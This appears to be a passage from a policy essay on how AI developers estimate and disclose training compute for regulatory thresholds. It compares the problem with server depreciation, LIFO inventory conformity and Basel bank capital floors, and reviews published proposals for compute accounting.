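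Burry argues that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, so a company that buys mostly these chips should not be lengthening the useful lives it assumes for its servers. In an article covered by Fortune, the investment manager Chris Brightman argues against comparing AI with earlier building booms, because steel mills and railway tracks had lives of 40 to 45 years, while the large technology companies depreciate AI hardware over five or six.

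Depreciating the $60 billion fleet over six years, the company charges $10 billion a year and still values the servers at $30 billion after three years. If they are worthless by then, it must write off the $30 billion at once. It should have charged $20 billion in each of those three years, so its reported results would have left out half of the cost.

Burry's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. A product cycle measures how often a better chip appears, not how long the old one is worth running. A chip too slow to train the newest models may still be used profitably for years to answer users' questions. Burry also wrote that all the large cloud companies had lengthened their server lives while buying these chips, but Amazon had shortened the lives of some of its servers ten months before he wrote. Six of the eight lengthenings in the table took effect by January 2023, before most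 of the spending on AI chips, and presumably reflected experience with ordinary servers.

That timing suggests a better version of the criticism, which is that the companies based their estimates on one kind of equipment and kept them as they bought another. A company that keeps its old figure has no change to disclose. Alphabet still generally used six years for servers and networking equipment in 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*, a machine-written summary. Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Flags Wording, Methodology Updates In Google Parent Alphabet's Fresh Filing* (2026) reported that Burry drew attention to new phrases about past asset performance and expected technology in Alphabet's description of useful lives.

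Some evidence supports the companies. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the 2022 change to software that made existing equipment more efficient. On the July 2026 call, she said that demand for computing still exceeded supply and that spot prices reflected this. She was answering questions about growth, not about Burry, but equipment that customers are competing to rent is probably not obsolete. However, this evidence comes from a shortage, and if supply catches up, the oldest chips are likely to lose their customers first.

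"Fraud" is a strong word for an estimate that the companies publish, and Burry could make his calculation only because they disclose the useful lives they assume. Managers have real discretion over those lives, which is one of the questions in *The AI Chip Depreciation Debate*, a Darden business-school case. Disclosure could not settle the argument, because Burry and the companies disagree about how long the chips will stay useful, and nobody has yet run the newest ones for six years.

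Training compute should be easier to verify than server lifetimes, because a regulator would not have to wait six years to find out who was right. The regulator would have to check the developer's logs, however, because no later event would force a developer that reports too little compute to correct the total. A company that assumes too long a server life eventually has to retire the servers and take the loss, as Amazon did with part of its fleet.

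### A specimen note for compute

The note below applies the disclosure to a developer that lowers its utilisation figure from 40% to 34%. The model and all figures are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Training run | 10,000 chips for 30 days |
| Method | Hardware-based, unchanged |
| Peak speed | 10^15 FLOP/s per chip in a 16-bit format, unchanged |
| Utilisation | 34%, previously 40% |
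| Reason | The 40% was a forecast made before training. The 34% is the average for the whole run, calculated from logged tokens and 6 × P operations per token |
| Model and data | 100 billion parameters, 14.7 trillion tokens |
| Training compute | 0.88 × 10^25 FLOP, previously 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Effect of the change | −0.16 × 10^25 FLOP, or −15% |
| Threshold | The estimate moves from above to below 10^25 FLOP. It would equal the threshold at 38.6% utilisation |
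| Earlier models | No change, because the developer had already used measured utilisation for them |

The note contains more information than Meta or Amazon disclosed about their server lives. A reader can redo the calculation with the old 40% or any other utilisation figure and see that a difference of less than five percentage points changes the legal result. The 40% would have been an error under the IAS 8 test if it had been published after training, when the logs were already available.

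The token count is not an independent check here, because the developer calculated the 34% from it. A regulator should ask why the run was slower than forecast. If the chips sat idle more than expected, the lower total is right. If the developer trained on long texts, the chips may have spent the extra time comparing tokens with one another, which the 6 × P formula leaves out. If those comparisons added 18% to the operations the formula counts, the chips would have performed 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP after all. In a standard model with a width of 8,000, an average context of about 17,000 tokens would add that much.

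Under a rule that covers only changes, a developer that forecast 34% utilisation and achieved 40% could keep the forecast, report 0.88 × 10^25 FLOP, and have no change to disclose. Amazon states that it reviews its useful lives on an ongoing basis, but outsiders cannot see a review that leaves the figure unchanged. A rule for compute would need to make developers measure utilisation at the end of every run and publish the result beside the forecast, whether or not it changes the estimate.

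## Inventory costing in the United States: one method for tax and for investors

American companies depreciate servers under separate rules for tax, so a longer server life in the accounts raises reported profit without raising the tax bill. But a company that uses last-in, first-out (LIFO) inventory costing for tax must generally also use it in its reports to owners and lenders, even though it would prefer to show a low profit for tax and a high one to investors. Companies that use LIFO also disclose the difference between their inventory figure and the one another method would give, so readers can convert the accounts. AI developers could similarly be required to give every reader the same compute figure and to disclose enough for readers to recalculate it.

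### Two profits from one sale

Suppose a shop starts the year with one lamp that cost $10, buys an identical one for $14 and then sells one for $20. Under first-in-first-out costing (FIFO), it deducts the $10 cost of the older lamp, and under last-in-first-out costing (LIFO), it deducts the $14 cost of the newer one.

| | FIFO | LIFO |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | $20 | $20 |
| Cost deducted | $10 | $14 |
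| Profit | $10 | $6 |
| Tax at the 21% federal rate | $2.10 | $1.26 |
| Recorded cost of the remaining lamp | $14 | $10 |

Which item a customer bought doesn't affect whether a business can use LIFO. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the method does not depend on the type of business or on whether anyone can identify the goods on hand.

If the shop sells the other lamp for $20 the next year and does not replace it, its profit that year is $6 under FIFO and $10 under LIFO. The total over both years is $16 either way, so LIFO only delays the tax. But a company that keeps replacing its stock while prices rise can delay it indefinitely.

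### The conformity rule

Under the LIFO conformity rule in section 472 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, a company may use LIFO for tax only if it uses no other method to calculate that year's profit in reports to its owners or in statements for credit purposes, such as those given to a bank. The section does not require a company that uses LIFO in its accounts to use it for tax.

Since 1984, section 472 has treated a group of financially related companies as one taxpayer for this purpose, so a subsidiary cannot use LIFO for tax while its parent reports the group's profit under FIFO.

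A company can easily adopt LIFO by filing a statement with its tax return for the first year it uses the method. It therefore already knows how prices moved that year when it decides. An AI developer that declared its estimation method after finishing a training run would have the same advantage. Leaving LIFO is harder because the company must keep using it unless the tax authority requires another method or approves a written application to change, according to FindLaw's *Revocation of election* (2025).

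If a company breaks the conformity rule in a later year, the Treasury may make it stop using LIFO. The company would then generally have to pay the tax it had delayed, so a company that has benefited from LIFO for longer has more to lose.

### What the rule leaves open

The exceptions are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements incident to adoption and use of LIFO inventory method* (2012). A company may use another method in internal management reports, in reports covering less than a year, and to value inventory on its balance sheet. It may also give investors a profit figure based on another method if it clearly labels the figure as supplementary and keeps it off the face of the income statement. In the regulations' example, a company tells analysts that it earned $6.00 a share and would have earned $8.20 under FIFO.

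The exception for shorter periods does not cover a series of interim reports that use the same method and that a reader can combine to find the profit for the whole year. Such a series counts as a single report, so four quarterly FIFO reports could break the rule.

LIFO itself comes in several versions, which differ in how they value stock added during the year. In another of the regulations' examples, a company starts with 10 units at 10 cents each, buys 10 more at prices rising from 11 to 14 cents, and ends with 15. The regulations give the closing inventory under three versions of LIFO. The table adds FIFO and the profit from selling the other five units at an assumed 20 cents each.

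| Method | Closing inventory | Cost deducted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFO, added stock at the year's earliest prices | $1.61 | $0.69 | $0.31 |
| LIFO, added stock at the year's average price | $1.65 | $0.65 | $0.35 |
| LIFO, added stock at the year's latest prices | $1.69 | $0.61 | $0.39 |
| FIFO | $1.80 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The company must keep using its chosen version for tax but may use a different one for investors. It could report a profit of 31 cents to the tax authority and 39 cents (26% more) to its shareholders and still satisfy the conformity rule.

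The company may also use different cost estimates in the two reports, include different costs, and classify an item as inventory in one and a capital asset in the other. In compute terms, the rule fixes the method but not the inputs or the boundary. The tax authority can limit the confusion by requiring the company to reconcile the two inventory values. The company must also keep records detailed enough for an official to verify its calculation.

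Even a fully specified method leaves the company some control over the result. Suppose the lamp shop sells both lamps for a total of $40. If it buys no more, its cost is $24 and its profit is $16 under either method. If it buys another lamp for $15 on the last day of the year, its LIFO cost rises to $29 and its profit falls to $11, while its FIFO profit stays at $16. Similarly, a developer that had to use 6 × P × D could train more on long texts, which take extra compute that the formula leaves out.

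### The LIFO reserve

The LIFO reserve is the amount by which inventory would be higher under FIFO. In the first lamp example, it is $4. A reader can use it to convert both inventory and profit to FIFO.

The cost of goods sold is opening inventory plus purchases minus closing inventory. Purchases are the same under both methods. If the reserve is R₀ at the start of the year and R₁ at the end, then

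FIFO cost = LIFO cost − (R₁ − R₀)

and profit before tax is higher under FIFO by R₁ − R₀, the increase in the reserve.

Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery, disclosed the figures needed for this in its annual report for 2025, listed on the SEC's *Form 10-K* (2026) page. It uses LIFO for about 70% of its inventory. Its reserve rose by $441 million, from $3,864 million at the end of 2024 to $4,305 million at the end of 2025. The table is in millions of dollars.

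| | As reported | Adjustment | Under FIFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory, end of 2024 | 16,827 | +3,864 | 20,691 |
| Inventory, end of 2025 | 18,135 | +4,305 | 22,440 |
| Cost of goods sold, 2025 | 44,752 | −441 | 44,311 |
| Profit before tax, 2025 | 11,541 | +441 | 11,982 |

Under FIFO, inventory at the end of 2025 would have been 24% higher, but profit before tax would have been only 3.8% higher. This is because the reserve had built up over many years, and only its increase during 2025 affects that year's profit.

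The adjustment can also reduce profit. ExxonMobil estimated that the replacement cost of its inventory exceeded the LIFO value by about $10 billion at the end of 2024 and $7 billion at the end of 2025. If replacement cost is close to FIFO cost, as it usually is for goods that sell quickly, FIFO would have reduced 2025 profit before tax by about $3 billion, from $41.3 billion to $38.3 billion. Because both estimates are rounded, the true decrease could be anywhere from $2 billion to $4 billion.

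A method that usually gives the lower profit can therefore give the higher one in some years. A company committed to LIFO can't switch to FIFO for just those years, just as a developer under the fixed-method rule couldn't switch formulas for one awkward model.

### The price of a higher profit

If Caterpillar gave up LIFO, it would eventually owe tax on the $4.3 billion reserve. At the federal rate, that would be about $0.9 billion if all of the inventory were subject to federal tax. Without LIFO, Caterpillar would have reported $441 million more profit before tax in 2025. It has kept LIFO, which suggests that it values the tax saving more than the higher reported profit.

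However, this is weak evidence about companies in general, because companies with large LIFO reserves are the ones that save the most tax by using LIFO. A company that uses FIFO while prices rise may be giving up a tax saving to impress investors, but it normally publishes no LIFO figure, so readers can't calculate the saving. It may also have other reasons for using FIFO, such as simpler records, little inventory, or goods that get cheaper over time.

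The exceptions also weaken the conflict between the two incentives. A LIFO company can tell investors in its notes what it would have earned under FIFO, so using LIFO does little harm to its standing with investors who read them. The conflict remains where investors look only at the headline profit, or where loan agreements or bonuses depend on it.

### One compute figure for every reader

A conformity rule for compute could require a developer to use the same figure for a model in its technical papers, energy reports, reports to regulators and statements to investors. A developer that reported 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP to the European Commission could not then publish a paper giving 1.1 × 10^25 for the same model and boundary. It would have to label any result from another method as supplementary, as LIFO companies do.

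This would restrain developers only if they sometimes want a high figure, and they have some reasons to. A developer raising money may want to show that it can manage very large training runs, and one claiming a research tax credit would want to attribute many chip-hours to research. A company that modifies another developer's model would prefer a high figure for the original, because that helps it stay below the one-third limit in the EU guidelines.

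But these reasons are weaker than a listed company's interest in high profits. A developer can impress investors with its spending, number of chips or test results without giving a total in FLOP. A low figure can also impress them, as DeepSeek's reported chip-hours did by suggesting that it had trained a strong model cheaply. Developers usually want a low figure in energy reports, as they do for the compute threshold.

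A listed company has to publish its profit, but a developer can decline to publish a compute figure. California's SB 53, for instance, does not require one in transparency reports. If every published figure could bind a developer in its dealings with regulators, its lawyers would probably advise against publishing one, and the rule could leave outsiders with less information than they have now.

Comparing reports is still a useful check, even when a developer has the same incentive in all of them. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days used 7.2 million chip-hours. At 700 watts each, the rated power of an H100, they would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the developer reported that much electricity but only 3.6 million chip-hours, a regulator would have good reason to ask what the rest of the electricity was used for.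 A gap of 10% or 20% would prove little, because chips do not always run at their rated power.

Any compute rule should be stricter than the LIFO rule about differences in inputs and boundary. Otherwise, a developer could publish a higher figure in a paper and justify it by citing a different utilisation or the inclusion of synthetic data. Some differences are legitimate because the boundary differs between laws, but the developer should have to reconcile the figures line by line.

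### What a reader needs to recompute an estimate

The input-disclosure rule would require much more disclosure than a LIFO reserve does. To calculate a model's compute by both methods, a reader would need at least the following.

| Input | Method | Necessary detail | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours | Hardware-based | Chip-hours for each type of chip | The approximate cost of the run |
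| Peak speed | Hardware-based | The number format in each part of the run | Part of the training technique |
| Utilisation | Hardware-based | How the developer measured it, and over which hours | How efficiently the developer uses its chips |
| Active parameters | Architecture-based | The number used for each token, as well as the total | The model's size and roughly what it costs to run |
| Tokens in each phase | Architecture-based | Tokens learned from and tokens only generated, including repeats | The amount of data and the balance between training phases |

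For long texts, the reader would also need the context lengths and the model's width. The developer would have to say whether its hardware-based figure includes recalculated activations. Unless the developer stated which activities each result covers, a reader could not tell whether a gap between the two came from a poor estimate or from counting different activities.

Developers object that these inputs are trade secrets. This is a serious objection, because withholding one input may not protect it. If a developer publishes an architecture-based total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and 15 trillion training tokens but keeps the number of parameters secret, anyone can calculate it:

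1.1 × 10^25 / (6 × 15 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^11

The model has about 120 billion active parameters. Hardware inputs reveal less, because the same total compute could come from training a large model on little data or a small one on a lot.

Meta and DeepSeek published both sets of inputs for some models, so disclosure is possible. But they also released the weights of those models, which reveal the number of parameters anyway. A developer that sells access to a closed model has more to lose by publishing these inputs.

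### Two totals in public, the inputs to the regulator

Caterpillar publishes the reserve but not what it paid for each part, though the tax authority can inspect the records behind the LIFO figure. Similarly, a compute rule could require the developer to publish its total by both methods and give the inputs to the regulator.

For Model 1 in the first section, the public would see 0.9 × 10^25 by the hardware-based method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the architecture-based method. The difference of 0.2 × 10^25 corresponds to the LIFO reserve. From it, the public could tell that the choice of method decides the legal result, but could not learn the number of parameters or tokens.

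Developers could easily defeat this by calculating utilisation from 6 × P × D, which makes the two totals equal. To prevent that, at least one total would have to come from a separate measurement, such as logs of the operations the chips performed.

Disclosing only to the regulator protects secrets better, and the EU already uses this approach for most technical documentation. But someone at the regulator then has to do the recalculation. If the figures are public, researchers can compare models from many developers and notice an odd figure that a small office would miss. Publishing both totals would let researchers tell the regulator which models to examine, while revealing little secret information.

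Even then, disclosure would not change which figure counts. Caterpillar reports a $4.3 billion reserve and still calculates its tax using LIFO, because the law permits it. Likewise, a gap between two compute totals would matter only if the law required the developer to justify the lower figure or allowed the regulator to replace it.

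## Bank capital: a floor under the banks' own models

Bank regulators already replace a company's own figure when it is too low. Many large banks use internal models to estimate how risky their assets are, and the estimates determine how much capital they must hold. Under the output floor, which regulators agreed on internationally in 2017, a bank's total can't fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. The highest-estimate rule would set the same kind of floor for training compute, but at 100%.

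### Risk-weighted assets

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, the sum of the bank's loans and other assets, each multiplied by a weight for its risk. The basic minimum is 8%, so a €100 million loan requires €8 million of capital if its weight is 100%, or €4 million if its weight is 50%.

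Under the standardised approach, regulators set the weights. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank estimates the inputs, and the regulators' formula converts them into a weight. The main inputs are the probability that the borrower defaults within a year and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. For a company loan with 2.5 years to run, a default probability of 0.5% and a loss of 45% give a weight of about 70%. If the bank puts the probability at 0.25% instead, the weight falls to 49%, and the minimum capital for a €100 million loan falls from €5.6 million to €4.0 million. Halving the loss estimate halves the weight.

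Low estimates help a bank because capital is an expensive way to fund loans. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. If new inputs reduce its risk-weighted assets to €80 billion, the ratio rises to 12.5%, although its capital and loans haven't changed. It can then lend more or pay higher dividends.

The internal approach resembles a compute rule that prescribes the formula but lets developers estimate utilisation themselves. The differences between banks' results under this approach are therefore useful evidence about the effect of letting firms estimate their own inputs.

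### The same borrowers at 32 banks

The best evidence comes from the *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, a July 2013 report by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation. The committee gave 32 large banks in 13 jurisdictions a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank supplied the inputs it used for the listed borrowers to which it had exposure. Because the borrowers were the same, differences in the inputs came almost entirely from the practices of banks and their supervisors.

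The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but not on how risky each one was. They disagreed most about losses after a default. For many of the governments, the middle half of the loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Many banks used a single loss figure for most of the list, and that figure could differ widely between banks. When the committee replaced every loss estimate with the median for that borrower, the spread of the weights for governments fell by about 70%.

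Using a fixed loss figure is much like assuming the customary 40% utilisation. Banks have a better excuse than AI developers for using a fixed figure, because large borrowers rarely default and the banks had little data.

The committee assumed that every bank started with a capital ratio of 10%. It then recalculated each bank's risk-weighted assets using the median risk weights for governments, banks and companies, and kept the amount of capital the same. One bank's ratio would fall to 7.8%, and another's would rise to 11.8%. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would change by no more than one percentage point.

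Only two banks' capital ratios would have fallen by more than a point, and the other eight outliers' ratios would have risen. So most of the outliers were using higher weights than their peers, which would be surprising if banks mainly used their freedom to report less risk. But this doesn't show that banks in general were cautious, because the median would be too low if most of them underestimated the risk, and the committee had no true level of risk to compare with. It did find that internal weights were lower than the standardised weights for loans to banks and companies at all but two banks, though higher for loans to governments at 20 banks.

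The recalculation covered only about 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets for lending, and the committee expected the effect to be substantially larger if the same differences extended to the rest. But the committee also attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average weights across a wider sample of more than 100 banks to real differences in what the banks held.

The committee ran a similar test on trading, where banks hold securities and derivatives whose prices change daily. For its December report, also titled *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 17 banks calculated the capital they would need for the same invented portfolios. For one diversified portfolio, the results ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million. Adding more complex products widened the range to €6.3 million–€19.7 million, with the highest result about three times the lowest. The standard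 deviation was 24% to 30% of the mean.

Part of the spread came from choices that a regulator could standardise. When the committee removed differences in three of them, including how many years of data the banks used, the spread in one of the main risk measures fell by about a third. Supervisors also added to the spread by requiring banks to multiply their model results by different factors. In an earlier round with 15 banks, which the Basel Committee (2013) reported in January, using the same factor for every bank reduced the standard deviation from 31% of the mean to 23%. Doing so made little difference in the later round, because the factors had become more alike.

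### The output floor

Before 2017, some regulators used an older set of standard weights to set a floor under banks' internal models, but the floor had itself become a source of inconsistency. The Basel Committee reported in July 2013 that the level ranged from 80% to 100%, that countries calculated it differently, and that several had dropped it. For the 16 banks it constrained, the floor added between almost nothing and nearly 80% to risk-weighted assets.

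The output floor of 2017 uses one percentage and a common standard method:

Risk-weighted assets = the higher of (internal-model figure) and (0.725 × standardised figure)

The table applies it to two invented banks, with amounts in billions of euros.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised figure | 100 | 100 |
| Internal-model figure | 60 | 80 |
| Floor (72.5% of the standardised figure) | 72.5 | 72.5 |
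| Risk-weighted assets | 72.5 | 80 |
| Minimum capital at 8% | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Minimum capital without the floor | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Because of the floor, Bank A needs another €1 billion of capital. The floor has no effect on Bank B, whose model already gives more than 72.5% of the standardised figure.

The comparison uses the bank's total, so a bank can still keep a very low figure for mortgages if its figures for other assets are high enough. A rule for compute would also have to apply either to the total or to each phase of training. Suppose the hardware-based method gives 0.7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 0.25 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and the architecture-based method gives 0.8 × 10^25 and 0.1 × 10^25. The totals are 0.95 × 10^25 and 0.9 × 10^25, both below the European threshold. Taking the higher figure for each phase gives 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it.

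The EU is introducing the floor in stages under its amended Capital Requirements Regulation.

| Year | Floor |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% |
| 2027 | 60% |
| 2028 | 65% |
| 2029 | 70% |
| From 2030 | 72.5% |

Under this schedule, the floor is below Bank A's internal figure in 2026, equal to it in 2027 and above it from 2028. Until the end of 2029, banks may also limit the resulting increase to 25% of the internal-model figure. Until the end of 2032, the floor calculation uses lower standardised weights for some unrated companies and low-risk mortgages. Phasing in the floor gives banks time to raise capital, but a compute rule would need less of a phase-in because a developer only has to recalculate a figure.

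### The American double calculation

The US rule is closer to the highest-estimate rule. Holland & Knight's legal alert *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* describes how the largest and most international banks calculate their capital ratios twice, once with the standardised approach and once with internal models, and are bound by the stricter result. The standardised figure is not reduced to 72.5%, so Banks A and B would both have to use the standardised €100 billion if the two calculations had the same minimum ratio.

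American regulators now want to abolish this rule. Their proposal of 19 March 2026 would replace the two calculations with a single standardised method, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). Banks with large trading businesses could still seek approval to use models for market risk. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that the new standardised requirements for market and operational risk are meant partly to avoid the perceived uncertainty and volatility of model-based methods.

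The old rule was still in force in early December 2026. In November, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, asked a judge to dismiss a lawsuit about the proposal because the new rules were still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Michelle Bowman, who heads the Fed's bank supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote to finalise the rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

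Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, puts the resulting cut in the largest banks' requirements at about 5%, whereas a 2023 draft would have raised them by up to 20%. These figures show that a standardised method is not necessarily strict, because the result depends on the weights regulators choose. They cover the whole package, so they don't isolate how much capital the double calculation adds.

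### Objections to the floor

The most common objection is that a floor makes capital less sensitive to risk. If one bank's model gives €40 billion and another's gives €70 billion, and both have a standardised figure of €100 billion, the floor raises both to €72.5 billion. The first bank's loans may really be safer, but the 2013 studies also showed that some differences between banks come from their models rather than their loans. A floor limits how much a bank can benefit from those differences.

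A binding floor may also encourage banks to take more risk. Suppose Bank A can lend €1 billion either to a very safe company with an internal weight of 30% or to a weaker one with an internal weight of 90%. Both have a standardised weight of 100%. Without the floor, the safer loan would require €24 million of capital and the riskier one €72 million. While the floor binds, each requires €58 million. The weaker company pays more interest, so the bank has a reason to prefer it. This incentive is limited because each such loan raises the bank's internal figure faster than its floor, and after enough of them the floor stops binding. Supervisors can also demand extra capital from an individual bank that takes too much risk.

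Calculating everything twice costs money, especially for a bank with millions of loans. The extra cost may be smaller than it appears, because even banks with approved models use the standardised approach for some of their loans. In mid-2012 that approach covered more than 20% of exposures at the larger banks. The American proposal reduces the cost by dropping most of the internal models and keeping a standardised calculation.

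These objections are weaker for compute. The two compute methods estimate the same number of operations, so there is no equivalent of a safe loan that deserves a lower figure. A second calculation for a finished run needs only a few inputs, which the developer should already have. The Basel Committee also values some variety in banks' risk management because banks that all behave alike can make a crisis worse, but variety in how developers count operations has no such benefit.

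### Who sets the inputs

The output floor works because regulators prescribe both the second method and its weights, so a bank can't lower the floor by becoming more optimistic about its borrowers. If developers set the inputs to every method, they can produce the lowest estimate they can defend under each, and the highest-estimate rule only requires them to report the largest of these. That is how Model 2 in the first section fell back below the threshold, at 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator had fixed utilisation at 40%, the figure would have stayed at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

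An existing bank capital floor had this weakness when the Basel Committee tested it in June 2013 on portfolios of complex credit derivatives. The floor was 8% of a nominally standardised charge, but all ten participating banks calculated that charge using their own estimates of default and loss. The resulting floor varied more between banks than any of the openly model-based measures. The committee concluded that a floor may not reduce differences between banks if it depends on modelled inputs.

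Prescribing inputs makes estimates less accurate. If a regulator fixed utilisation at 50%, the value in the European Commission's examples, it would overstate compute by 43% for a run that achieved 35% and understate it by 17% for a run that achieved 60%. It would be better to prescribe how developers measure utilisation, and to use a fixed percentage only when they have no reliable measurement. The regulator could also fix the peak speed for each chip and number format, and decide whether to count recalculated activations.

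It can't prescribe the number of chip-hours or tokens, which are facts about the run. The standardised approach has the same limit because it relies on the bank to report how much it has lent and to whom. An accurate highest estimate therefore depends on someone checking the developer's records.

### The upward bias

Taking the higher of two estimates introduces an upward bias, even if both were made honestly. When one is too high and the other too low, the rule always yields the one that is too high.

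Suppose the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, are right on average, and have a standard deviation of σ. Their midpoint is then also right on average. The average gap between them is 2σ/√π, and the higher estimate is half of that gap above the midpoint. Its average is therefore

true value + σ/√π

If σ is 20% of the true value, the higher of two estimates is on average 11% too high. Using the highest of three estimates of the same quality would raise this to 17%. If a developer can choose which estimate to report and reports the lower of two, its figure will be on average 11% too low.

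The bias is smaller if the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, as compute estimates that share inputs often will be. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 8%. The bias also shrinks as the estimates improve, to just under 3% for independent estimates with a standard deviation of 5%. A developer near the threshold would therefore benefit from measuring its compute carefully, whereas under free choice it benefits from having two estimates far apart.

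The table shows how often a model's estimated compute would be above the European threshold if each estimate has a standard deviation of 20%. True compute is in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| True compute | One estimate | Lower of two (free choice) | Higher of two (highest-estimate rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2% | Under 1% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 8% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
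| 1.1 | 68% | 46% | 89% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 64% | 96% |

The highest-estimate rule catches many more of the models that are really above the threshold. At 1.2 times the threshold, it misses 4% of models, while free choice misses 36%. But it also wrongly catches more models just below the threshold. At 0.9 times the threshold, nearly half would face duties that the law doesn't intend for them, compared with 29% under a single estimate.

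This matters little for the largest developers, because at fourfold growth a year, an 11% increase takes less than a month. A developer that deliberately stays below the threshold would have to leave slightly more room. To keep the risk of exceeding it to 5%, the developer could plan a run of up to 0.75 × 10^25 FLOP under a rule with one estimate and 0.72 × 10^25 under the highest-estimate rule. Most of the room is needed because the estimates are poor.

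The calculation does not cover methods that are wrong in a consistent direction, which could do more damage. For DeepSeek-V3, using the 8-bit peak speed with 40% utilisation gave 2.4 times the architecture-based estimate, and a rule that takes the highest estimate would adopt this mistake if it allowed that combination. A regulator could instead average the estimates, for example with the harmonic mean, but a developer could then lower the result with one low estimate.

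### Whether a fraction would suit compute

A floor below 100% reduces the upward bias. The developer would report the higher of its own estimate and a fraction of the figure from the prescribed method. The table again assumes that the developer's estimate is honest and that each method has a standard deviation of 20%.

| Fraction of the prescribed figure | Average bias | Prescribed figure at which the floor reaches 10^25 FLOP |
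|---|---|---|
| 100% | +11% | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| 90% | +6% | 1.11 × 10^25 |
| 72.5% | +2% | 1.38 × 10^25 |

The 72.5% fraction removes nearly all of the bias but also most of the protection. In the first section's example, the highest of the four estimates for the two models was 1.2 × 10^25. The developer could still report both models below the threshold, because 72.5% of that estimate is 0.87 × 10^25. The fraction allows this for any model whose highest estimate is below 1.38 × 10^25, which is more lenient than the 1.29 × 10^25 that the European Commission's 30% margin allows.

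Regulators set the floor at a fraction of the standard requirement so that a bank with good models and safe loans can hold less capital than the standard weights imply. That reason doesn't apply to compute. The 72.5% figure was a compromise between regulators who wanted a stricter floor and those who wanted a looser one, and wasn't based on a measurement of model error. For compute, the fraction should depend on the prescribed method's accuracy. If its error is around 10%, a fraction of about 90% would make sense.

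A floor set at a low fraction of the hardware-based estimate would still catch very large gaps, such as the tenfold one for Llama 3.2 1B. Even 72.5% of that model's hardware-based estimate is 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, well above the threshold for a general-purpose model. But a floor would also include any computation the formula leaves out, such as running the teacher models, whether or not the law counts it. The regulator would have to decide which computation counts before applying the floor.

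Once a regulator trusts a method and can check its inputs, it could also follow the American proposal and use that method alone. A single figure has no upward bias if the method is right on average, and the developer couldn't choose between estimates. The developer's own estimate would then matter mainly for training techniques that the prescribed method doesn't yet cover.

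## Three proposed sets of rules for counting compute

Three groups have published detailed proposals for how AI developers should count training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published the brief *Measuring Training Compute* in May 2024. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) criticise parts of that brief and propose seven principles of their own. Erben and colleagues build on the brief in a Joint Research Centre study from October 2025, but they ask developers for two estimates. The European Commission's guidelines, published three months earlier, require only one.

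### One method or two

The Frontier Model Forum wants the choice of method to be "context dependent". A developer may put details of the model's design into a formula, or multiply chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The Forum calls the formula more precise and often preferable, but accepts the quicker hardware calculation because a developer can use it to find which models need the more precise count.

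The Forum's hardware calculation leaves out utilisation, so it gives an upper limit on the compute used. For 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, the limit for a ten-day run is 0.86 × 10^25 FLOP. Real utilisation is always below 100%, so this run must be below the European threshold and needs no second estimate. For a 30-day run, the limit is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, so a second estimate is needed.

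The procedure is less safe if the quick estimate already includes an assumed utilisation, because the estimate can then be too low. The developer can stop if the first result is below the threshold and recalculate if it is above. The model is then classified as above the threshold only if both estimates are above it, just as if the developer always reported the lower of the two. The Forum's brief has no rule against stopping at a convenient result.

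Casper and colleagues list context-dependent calculation among the practices that would let developers game the count. But they don't choose a formula either. They would allow reasonable estimates and leave guidance on methods and error margins to regulators or standards bodies. Their first principle does favour the hardware-based method, because the principle covers all the compute a developer uses, including operations that the final model did not need in theory. One of their examples is dropout, which sets some of a network's values to zero during training, although the chips still perform the multiplications by zero.

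Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation in the main text of their study, but call for reports by both methods in the summary. In the annex, a template for guidance, they define the final figure as the harmonic mean of the two results. These positions are partly compatible, since a regulator could rely mainly on one method and still collect figures from both. But they count protecting the model's design among the advantages of the hardware-based method, and still ask for parameter counts in the annex.

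Industry groups asked the Commission for flexibility. Its draft guidelines already let providers choose the approach that suited their operations, according to Mondaq's *Clarifying Obligations Under the AI Act*. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that because no standard method exists, companies should be free to use "robust estimation methods" if they can explain them. It also asked the AI Office to support international standards so that European rules would not diverge from practice elsewhere. The BSA (2025), a software industry association, objected to the threshold itself, calling it rigid and a source of legal uncertainty.

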